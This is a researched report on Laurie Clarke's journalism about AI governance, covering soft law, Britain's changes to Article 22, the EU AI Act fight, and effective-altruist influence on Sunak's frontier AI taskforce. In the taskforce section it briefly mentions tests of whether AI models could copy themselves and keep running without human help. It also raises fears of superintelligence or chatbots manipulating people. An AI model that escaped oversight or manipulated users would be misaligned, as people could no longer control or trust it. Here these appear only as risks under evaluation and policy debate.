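# Laurie Clarke's reporting on AI policy and AI safety

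## Who is Laurie Clarke, and what did the early reporting say about governing AI?

Laurie Clarke is a British technology journalist who has reported on the regulation of artificial intelligence for Tech Monitor, the New Statesman and Politico Europe. Clarke has written about the making of the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets duties according to the risk a system poses, and about how people who fear an AI catastrophe have influenced British policy. Clarke has also covered whether AI companies let governments test their models before release.

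The fullest open record of Clarke's career is The Org's *Laurie Clarke*, a profile on a site that publishes company staff lists. Clarke studied psychology at University College London and journalism at the University of Glasgow, and became a staff writer at the technology publisher IDG in April 2018. Clarke then spent a few months at WIRED UK and almost two years, from February 2020 to December 2021, at New Statesman Tech. Clarke's articles from this period also ran in Tech Monitor, a business technology publication. Its *All articles by Laurie Clarke* lists pieces on AI, computer chips, Amazon's taxes and transatlantic data transfers. Clarke went freelance in January 2022, and Raconteur's *Laurie Clarke* mentions work in the Observer. Clarke joined Politico Europe in May 2023. The Org still lists that as Clarke's job, but its profile is undated, and no open page shows whether Clarke works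 there in December 2026.

Politico blocks the research tools used for this report from opening its author page for Clarke and Clarke's September 2023 article on AI-risk advocates and then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government. The report therefore covers Clarke's Politico articles only through descriptions in independent publications.

Clarke joined Politico while the politics of AI was changing fast. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, according to Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). At the end of May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk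 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This worry is usually called existential risk, meaning the risk that something, here advanced AI, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Much of the money for work on it came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

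British policy changed in the same months. In March 2023 ministers published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. By June they had set up a taskforce to study the most capable general-purpose models, which the government came to call frontier AI, and Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety.

### The soft-law article

Two years earlier, Clarke had been writing about a more basic problem, how little law applied specifically to AI. In *AI is mostly governed by 'soft law'. But that is set to change*, a 2021 article for Tech Monitor, Clarke likened the state of binding legislation to the Wild West. Companies and public bodies had filled the gap with principles, standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary. Lawyers call these soft law because they set expectations that governments cannot directly enforce.

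Clarke based the article on a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI, published between 2001 and 2019, which researchers at Arizona State University had compiled. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. One of the researchers, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, told Clarke that about 70% of the programmes did not publicly disclose any enforcement mechanism, and that organisations would abandon a programme once enforcing it was no longer in their interest.

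Clarke reported the figures accurately. Gutierrez and a colleague, Gary Marchant, gave the same ones in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, which says that about 30% of programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, leaving the 70% that did not. This is a generous measure of enforcement, because *Soft law 2.0*, the Arizona team's longer essay for the OECD's AI site, counts staff training, internal committees and commitment from senior executives as mechanisms, along with verification by outsiders. A company's programme could therefore be among the 30% without anyone outside the company checking anything. However, a programme that publishes no mechanism may still have one. More than half of the programmes were recommendations or strategies and another quarter were statements of principle, while certification schemes and similar voluntary programmes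 made up 16 of the 634.

Clarke also wrote that companies' role in drafting standards had eroded the standards' credibility, and that firms using AI had earned a reputation for "ethics washing", meaning they put an ethical label on technology that met no official standard. Angela Daly, a reader in law and technology at Strathclyde University, said industry sometimes uses ethics to look busy, because there is more appetite to regulate a sector that seems unregulated.

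It is less clear how far companies dominated, and Clarke included evidence against the charge by reporting that the public sector had created more than a third of the programmes. In the regional breakdown in *Soft law 2.0*, the categories that include private companies, alone or in alliances, add up to about 55% of American programmes, 66% of international ones and only 30% of European ones. Governments and their alliances accounted for around 81% in Europe. The suspicion that companies wrote the programmes therefore fits the United States much better than Europe, where the EU was then writing the AI Act.

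The Arizona researchers also saw the wish to avoid regulation differently from Daly. *Soft law 2.0* lists it among the incentives that make voluntary schemes work, citing the age-rating system that video game publishers created to keep government out of their business. Both views can be right, because the value of soft law depends a good deal on whether firms expect hard law to follow. A firm has a reason to make its voluntary scheme work if it expects a law should the scheme fail. Otherwise, it can adopt the scheme in name only.

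In 2021 Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Tübingen, told Clarke that AI governance had gone through three phases. Companies, scientific institutions and governments began publishing abstract guidelines around 2015 or 2016. From about 2019 academics increasingly objected that principles alone could not guarantee ethical AI. By 2021, he said, people were working out how to put principles into practice and drafting binding rules. The database supports at least the first date, as it contains only 20 programmes from the fourteen years up to 2014. Gutierrez was more cautious and expected soft law to keep a central role "for some time".

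Clarke also asked whether the voluntary codes could be a basis for legislation. Reviews of AI principles had found plenty of agreement. One identified eight common themes, including privacy, accountability and human control, and another, by Anna Jobin of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, identified five. Hagendorff thought the agreement was lopsided because people agreed on values that engineers could address with technical fixes and severely neglected other issues, such as badly paid data work, AI's environmental damage and job losses. The last example is debatable, because education and the displacement of labour made up the most frequent theme in the Arizona database, with 815 passages. But the researchers counted mentions, and a government can mention retraining in a national strategy without doing much about job losses, so Hagendorff may still be right.

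Daly doubted that AI had been developing outside the law. Daly told Clarke that data protection law already applied to it, as did consumer protection law in the private sector and constitutional and administrative law in the public sector. Daly thought lawmakers should first find out where these laws fell short, and did not think they had done so. Gutierrez offered some support for this view, citing recent US studies that found about 88% of the regulatory gaps AI created needed only a clarification or amendment of existing law, while about 12% needed a new law. Gutierrez added that future systems could change this very quickly. The estimate predates ChatGPT by about a year, so it is a poor guide to the general-purpose models that regulators argued about later.

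### Britain's plan for Article 22

Daly's argument depends on governments keeping their existing laws. In another 2021 article for Tech Monitor, *UK wants to remove the human from the loop in algorithmic decision making*, Clarke reported that Britain was considering weakening a law that directly affected AI. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law Britain carried over from the European Union, gave people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that had legal or similarly significant effects. They could also ask for a human to review such a decision. Clarke's examples were an algorithm that fires a gig worker and bank software that grants or refuses a mortgage on its own.

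A taskforce of Conservative politicians led by Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, pushed to remove Article 22. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, had asked them for ways to use Britain's freedom from EU rules. They called the article "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations that wanted to automate routine work. Their better argument, which Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections* quotes at length, was that Article 22 did not apply once a human had meaningfully reviewed an algorithm's output, even though that output could still be wrong, biased or impossible to explain. They wanted to replace it with a test of whether the automated profiling was legitimate or in the public interest. Failing that, they wanted the government to permit automated decisions and drop human review.

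The government did not go so far. Its consultation opened on 10 September 2021, according to *Data* (2022), the UK government's formal response. The consultation asked for evidence on whether Article 22 worked and how to reform it. The government accepted that some high-risk decisions might need human review, but complained that organisations could not tell when the safeguards applied. Clarke's headline therefore overstated the news, but the article's first sentence accurately describes the government as "considering whether to dilute or nullify" the provision.

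Neil Ross of the trade body techUK said industry had not asked for Article 22 to be removed, though he welcomed a chance to update it. The clearest objection in Clarke's article came from Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. He argued that courts and regulators rarely applied Article 22, because most decisions involving AI fell outside its narrow terms, so abolishing it could hardly free much innovation. But people refused a loan by a computer would lose the right to have someone at the bank review the decision. Clarke also noted that the EU let personal data flow to the UK on the understanding that British protection was essentially equivalent to its own, and that a weaker regime could endanger that agreement.

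Omer Tene, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, was more open to changing the rule. He said human reviewers who see an automated credit score are very unlikely to overrule it, since they could face liability or discipline if they did. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, saw the same weakness but strongly opposed removing the article. Its response to the consultation asked ministers to tighten the article so that it would also cover decisions in which an official merely rubber-stamps the computer's rating. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who ran the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas, told Computer Weekly that the human in the loop was there largely so that someone would be answerable when a system made a mistake.

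In June 2022, the government dropped its plan to remove Article 22. The Law Gazette reported that most respondents had opposed removal, and that ministers said they would recast the article as a right to specific safeguards instead of a general prohibition. After several changes of prime minister and a change of governing party, Parliament enacted that idea in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Section 80 of the Act replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

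Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, provided they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, still face a restriction close to the old one and generally require explicit consent or a basis in contract or law. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". This partly meets what the Public Law Project had wanted, because rubber-stamping should not count as meaningful. But a decision classed as solely automated now faces far fewer restrictions than before. With Parliament's approval, ministers may also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and on which decisions count as having a similarly significant effect.

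Joseph Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, objected on behalf of the Public Law Project that the type of data is a bad proxy for harm, since a decision can ruin someone whatever data it uses. Summers also opposed restoring the old article and argued for broader reform of the rules on public decisions, noting that officials can be nominally involved in a decision but lack the time or knowledge to question it.

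Clarke's worst case, in which software makes high-stakes decisions "with no recourse to appeal", did not happen, but the milder one did. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, the ICO, describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". How useful the right is will depend on what the ICO expects of companies, which is still unsettled. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March 2026, with a statutory code to come later. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

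### Clarke's own views and those of the people quoted

The clearest link between the two articles is their concern with enforcement. Clarke mostly relied on others here, citing Gutierrez on the missing mechanisms and Borgesius on the rarity of Article 22 cases. Clarke's own question was what auditors of AI systems are auditing for if no binding framework for AI ethics exists.

Clarke wrote more freely about corporate influence. The article says, without attribution, that industry involvement had eroded trust in standards and that companies had earned their reputation for ethics washing. Clarke also explained, again without attribution, that technical problems took priority because companies had until recently been much more active than governments, which is hard to reconcile with the database's count of public programmes. Summaries of Clarke's other articles from these years show the same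 interest. Clarke wrote in the New Statesman that value statements and training had done little to change the unequal nature of technology companies, and a Tech Monitor article covered the American bills that technology firms had lobbied hardest to influence.

Clarke also tended to attribute judgements to "experts". In the standfirst of the Article 22 piece, experts warn that the costs could outweigh the benefits. Of the two independent specialists Clarke quoted, Borgesius took roughly that view, while Tene thought it reasonable for Britain to reconsider the rule.

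Both articles cover harms that people already faced or could soon expect. In the soft-law article, Clarke's list of high-risk uses includes self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition and social credit scoring, but the list does not mention extinction. Clarke wrote another Tech Monitor article about a book that argued the field was on the wrong track, and its headline included the words "we have no idea how to reach human-like artificial intelligence".

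## What did Clarke report about the fight over the EU's AI Act, and how did it turn out?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on a text. For a Tech Monitor article later that year, Clarke asked industry bodies and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) what they would fight over, and drew on the 304 submissions to the Commission's consultation. She told readers to expect an "intense and heavily lobbied process".

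The process took three years. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The two sides struck a deal in December 2023, and the EU published the Act in July 2024.

### Which software counts as AI

The Commission's draft defined AI by technique, covering software that used machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods or statistical approaches to produce outputs such as predictions and decisions. techUK complained that the definition took in statistical software and even general computer programs. Huawei and IBM also asked for a narrower one. Lawyers and academics objected instead that a list of techniques would soon be out of date. They wanted a definition based on a system's properties or effects.

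Both groups got much of what they wanted. The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This describes what a system does, as the academics had asked. The Act's explanatory notes, in the official text from the Council of the EU, exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a payroll program that applies fixed tax rates should fall outside the law. Industry had wanted a definition limited to machine learning, but systems that reason from encoded knowledge still count. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) offer no exhaustive list, so companies must judge borderline software case by case.

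### What counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The draft's list of high-risk uses included biometric identification, critical infrastructure, policing and border control. techUK called the category "overly broad" and wanted it to cover only systems with a high probability of harming a user. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, thought the draft already favoured business too much and called it "company-centric".

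Negotiators kept the list and added some biometric systems to it, but they also exempted listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that only reformats job applications might therefore be exempt, while software that ranks applicants by profiling them would not be.

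This is close to what techUK wanted, though techUK's test would have been weaker. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a rare but severe harm can still count. It also protects people other than the user, which matters a lot in hiring, where the employer uses the software and the applicant suffers from its mistakes.

Companies decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, called self-assessment a victory for the technology industry. As a partial check, a company must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system and show regulators the assessment if they ask.

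Geese's side won a rule requiring certain organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use some high-risk systems. The rule applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers using certain systems. However, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note explaining the final deal to national governments, describes the assessment as a "light version" that is "relatively easy to comply with".

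The number of AI systems in the high-risk category is still unclear. In 2023, the privacy professionals' association IAPP cited a study of more than 100 systems that classed 18% as high-risk under the proposed rules and could not clearly classify about 40%. The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* shows it was still taking comments on a draft that June.

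### Subliminal techniques

The draft also banned AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour. Clarke reported that technology companies objected to the phrase, and that those selling targeted advertising, such as Facebook, especially wanted it clarified. techUK asked what it meant and what legal standard would apply.

The companies got more detail, but also a broader ban, which now covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. To be banned, a technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which under the explanatory notes includes serious financial harm. The ban applies even if the company intended none of this, because lawmakers extended it to systems that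 merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

The notes say that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An ordinary targeted advertisement is therefore probably allowed, but one that exploits a gambling addict's weakness might not be. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action, so the boundary between lawful advertising and harmful manipulation remains untested.

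### Small firms and the €7,000 estimate

Small companies were more worried about the cost of proving that they complied. The EU estimated that a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, would cost around €7,000. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance told Clarke that this covered only the audit, and that firms would also have to pay staff, and perhaps outside consultants, to prepare for it.

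Linck also complained about technical standards, which detail how a company can meet the law. Small firms rarely have time to sit on the committees that write them, so Linck expected large companies to shape them. These standards matter because following an official one creates a presumption that a company complies. IAPP reported in early 2022 that academics were calling standardisation the "real rulemaking" of the Act.

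The final law lets small firms file simpler technical documentation and scales its quality management requirements to their size. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. This should spare many small firms an external audit, but it does little about the staff time that Linck thought the estimate had left out.

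Standards remained central to the Act, but they arrived late. According to the Omnibus, this delay and slow preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Linck was right to see the reliance on standards as a weakness, although the documented problem so far is lateness, and large companies' control of the committees is a separate question. The €7,000 figure has not been tested because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

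### Facial recognition

Facial recognition was among the most contentious subjects, as Clarke had expected. The draft banned police from identifying people in public in real time, with exceptions. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public for any purpose. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, demanded an end to "legal backdoors for mass surveillance". Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, opposed banning entire classes of AI and said facial recognition also had security benefits. Geese told Clarke that interior ministers, who proved to be the main obstacle, were "adamant about wanting it".

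The campaigners did well at first. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time identification in public, after Voss's party failed to add exceptions. But most governments wanted to keep or widen the exceptions, and in the final talks they largely prevailed. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

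The conditions are fairly strict. A country must first pass a law allowing such use. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. In Silicon Republic's *What to expect if the EU passes the AI Act* (2023), Deirdre Clune, an Irish MEP from Voss's party, had described much the same position, with very limited uses and judicial approval.

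EDRi lost on several other points. The Act treats facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk but still lets police use it. The ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead. The ban also excludes border control areas, because the Act does not count them as publicly accessible.

The campaigners did win new bans on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Two other bans were narrower than they wanted. EDRi wanted to outlaw AI meant to predict criminal behaviour, but the Act forbids this only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Access Now, another rights group, wanted to ban emotion recognition outright, citing its use by US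 immigration officers. The Act bans it only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions.

### Did industry lobbying decide the outcome?

Clarke reported Geese's fear that big technology companies would have undue influence, and supported it with a figure about lobbying on another law. Commission officials had held 271 meetings on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and 75% of them were with industry lobbyists. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the 271 meetings covered both that law and the Digital Markets Act, and 192 of them, or about 71%, were with industry. The difference hardly affects Clarke's point, but neither figure measures lobbying on AI.

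Later counts by Corporate Europe Observatory produced similar results. The group found that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, and a separate count found that 66% of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act were with corporate interests. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), which draws on internal documents the group obtained, argues that companies weakened the Act through direct pressure, covert groups and experts they funded.

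Meetings show that companies had access but don't prove that they had influence. The narrower definition and the self-assessed exemption moved the law towards what companies had asked for, but the manipulation ban became broader despite their complaints. Company lobbying also explains little about the facial recognition exceptions, which the governments themselves wanted.

### The later fight over foundation models

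Clarke's article does not mention general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Developers train these models on large amounts of data, and other companies can build them into many products. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for them, and they became a major issue only after the article appeared. No openly available article by Clarke covers the dispute over them.

Just after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Parliament went much further in June 2023, asking developers to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register their models. By October the issue was blocking the talks, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fleming-Jones in *EU AI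 Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* links their resistance to industry pressure, including from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who lobbied for the French start-up Mistral and helped organise a protest letter from 150 companies. Negotiators compromised in the last round of talks, on 6–8 December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. A model initially falls into this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold ten times lower than governments had wanted but higher than Parliament's original position.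 Parliament kept binding rules but had to accept lighter ones for most models. The dispute then shifted to the code of practice that explains how to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of weakening the code, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU said it delayed the duties because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

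The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category for products. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. But lawmakers also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026.

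As a result, the high-risk rules that techUK, Linck and Voss argued about in 2021 do not yet bind any company. Even after the relevant deadline, a company can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it put the first unit on the market before that date and does not significantly change the design.

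## Did AI-risk advocates shape Rishi Sunak's policy, as Clarke reported?

Clarke wrote about the people advising the British government in 2023, when EU negotiators were arguing over the AI Act and Britain had no AI law to negotiate. Politico published Clarke's best-known article on AI, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who thinks AI may wipe out humanity.

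*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an October 2023 Byline Times investigation, cites the article for concerns about the doomers' effect on Sunak's agenda and about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites it for the claim that existential risk often eclipsed the harms AI was already causing. In *James Herbert's Quick takes*, Herbert (2023) told other users of the Effective Altruism Forum that the article was a fairly negative piece about effective altruism and British politics.

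These descriptions and the headline amount to three claims: that people with ties to effective altruism advised the government, that they changed its policy, and that the change drew attention away from present harms. The public evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and weak for the third. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) had made a similar complaint before Clarke did, in April, when Sunak had not yet announced the summit.

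### Who advised the government

A week before Clarke's article appeared, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, which names seven members of its advisory board. Paul Christiano, who co-founded ARC and had run a team at OpenAI, had the clearest ties to effective altruism. The other AI researcher was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Three members held senior national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The last two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who also represented Sunak in preparing the summit.

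The movement had closer ties to the taskforce's technical work. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had long received grants from the movement's funders, helped plan the taskforce's research before the summit. Its first partners included ARC Evals (ARC's testing team) and two other AI-safety groups, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. However, the taskforce also hired the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project to develop tests of AI's social effects.

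The Citizens, the journalistic non-profit behind the Byline Times investigation, found that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main grantmaker. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. He also lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these relationships on its website.

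Byline Times went a little further than The Citizens' briefing and wrote that Krueger had "personally" received the $2.3 million. Grants of this size usually pay for a laboratory's staff and equipment, so the word may mislead. The other findings concern ties to industry and are little evidence about effective altruism. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, took about $10 million from Google over several years, and the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, had invested in Clifford's company.

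Christiano had the most serious conflict of interest, because he sat on the board of a government body that chose his organisation as a partner. Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce, did not say in the progress report whether Christiano had any part in the choice. He wrote only that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. The department did not reply when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

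Many of these ties have an innocent explanation. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher. He needed people who knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, and ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether their models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Effective altruists had paid for much of the research in this small field, so the government could hardly avoid them when recruiting from it. But a shortage of experts is also a reason to publish their interests, because it leaves officials less able to question the advice they get.

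The published lists may also understate the movement's presence. Herbert, who worked for Effective Altruism Netherlands, wrote that many effective altruists in policy jobs felt they should keep their involvement secret. The host of an event in Brussels once asked Herbert not to mention that job. This anecdote comes from Brussels rather than London, but it makes declared ties an unreliable measure of a network.

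### Did they change the policy?

The appointments came too late to explain Sunak's turn towards frontier AI. He announced the summit in June, and the progress report naming Christiano and Krueger came out in September. If advocates caused the change, they must have done so earlier and in other ways.

Hogarth's appointment is better evidence. In April 2023, two months before he took up the post, he had warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". He wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Sunak therefore chose a chair whose fears were already public. But his government passed no law binding the developers of frontier AI and made no attempt to merge them into a public laboratory. Instead, it set up a taskforce, held a summit and relied on companies' promises to let officials test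 their models. People worried about existential risk had much more influence on which AI problems the government took up than on what it did about them.

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, describes several other routes to ministers. Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for them to brief the British government too. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous and were recalling events from three years earlier, but their account gives company executives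 at least as large a role as effective altruists.

It also supports the reply that eminent scientists outside the movement had the same worry. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told a Cabinet Office minister that superintelligence carried huge risks. Someone at the meeting recalled him pointing out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting, and asking what a superintelligence could get people to do. Bengio is a slightly weaker example, because Krueger had helped his institute, Mila, obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. But Bengio was among the most respected researchers in the field, so a government seeking scientific advice on AI had good reason to ask him regardless of Mila's funding.

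Sunak also had his own motives. Dunn argues that Britain had no leading models after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the most it could do was convene the countries and companies that did. A safety summit suited a government in that position. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and understood the technology better than most politicians.

Two passages by Hogarth suggest that individuals and informal networks mattered. In the first progress report, he wrote that Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher, had "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in AI safety. Rajkumar had paused a doctorate to join in April 2023. Neither Byline Times nor The Citizens connected him with effective altruism, but his case shows how much a lone specialist could achieve there. In the second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) thanked an "emerging international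 network" of supporters. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth had learned that researchers were urging their contacts to join the taskforce and that others were using their goodwill with company leaders to promote it. This is probably the best public evidence for the kind of influence Clarke's headline describes. However, it concerns help with recruitment and access, and Hogarth did not say that the network lobbied ministers or that its members were effective altruists.

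Members of the movement mostly accepted that the movement had influence. In the discussion that Herbert started the day after Clarke's article, one commenter called the bad press "mostly just a product of success", and another thought the article indicated that working with insiders had been incredibly successful. Neither offered any evidence from inside government, and the second was relying on Clarke. Herbert disliked what he saw as an underlying story about a covert group with undue influence, but he thought there was a good chance that trying to guide society without wider participation was wrong.

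The sharpest factual objection was to a sentence that one commenter quoted from the article, which said effective altruists broadly believe superintelligent AI "should be pursued at all costs". Several people called this inaccurate, and they were probably right, because the claim is hard to reconcile with the movement's funding of research on how AI might kill everyone. One commenter acknowledged that some rationalists, members of a neighbouring online community, think superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, although "at all costs" would still be wrong. Nobody cited survey figures. If the quotation is accurate, the mistake is about the movement's beliefs and has little bearing on whether it had influence.

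In October 2023 another forum user wrote that Politico had a history of bad-faith coverage of effective altruism. The user was responding to an article about congressional fellows in Washington. The article was part of a series that the *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a list shared on the same forum, attributes to Brendan Bordelon. The user linked to a comment on Herbert's page, which includes the discussion of Clarke's article, so Clarke may have been one of the targets. But that discussion shows at most one disputed sentence and a hostile tone, which falls well short of bad faith.

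### Did existential risk crowd out present harms?

The AI Now Institute does not independently confirm this claim, because the only source it cites for it is Clarke's article. Its other evidence is a speech that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave in London on 1 November 2023, the summit's first day. Harris said that existential threats were profound and demanded global action. She then turned to threats "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential", and described people whom faulty and discriminatory AI systems had already hurt. AI Now reads the speech as an implicit answer to Sunak's agenda. That seems reasonable, but the speech shows only that the American government wanted a different balance, not that Britain had dropped work on present harms.

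The taskforce did some of that work itself. It prepared summit demonstrations on societal harm, as well as on misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In October it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI for social harms who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Eight outside experts reviewed *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit. They included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote an essay arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The reviewers only gave comments, so the list of reviewers doesn't show whose views the government followed.

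Chowdhury soon left. By February 2024 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that it would find "other ways of collaborating" with her. But Krueger left at the same time, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined to lead research on societal impacts, which the institute defined as how advanced systems affect the people who interact with them and what tasks people use them for. This could include a chatbot that manipulates its users, but would probably exclude the simpler software that refuses someone a loan or fires a gig worker, which Clarke had written about in 2021. The programme therefore covered present harms, but mainly those caused by the most advanced models.

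Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, gave the best-known kind of defence, that governments should discuss a technology's dangers before it spreads. He argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that nobody had held such a conversation about the internet, and that people were still suffering cyberattacks and other online harms as a result. He wrote that "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions at Bletchley but by no means all. Meta, for example, sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to make the optimists' case.

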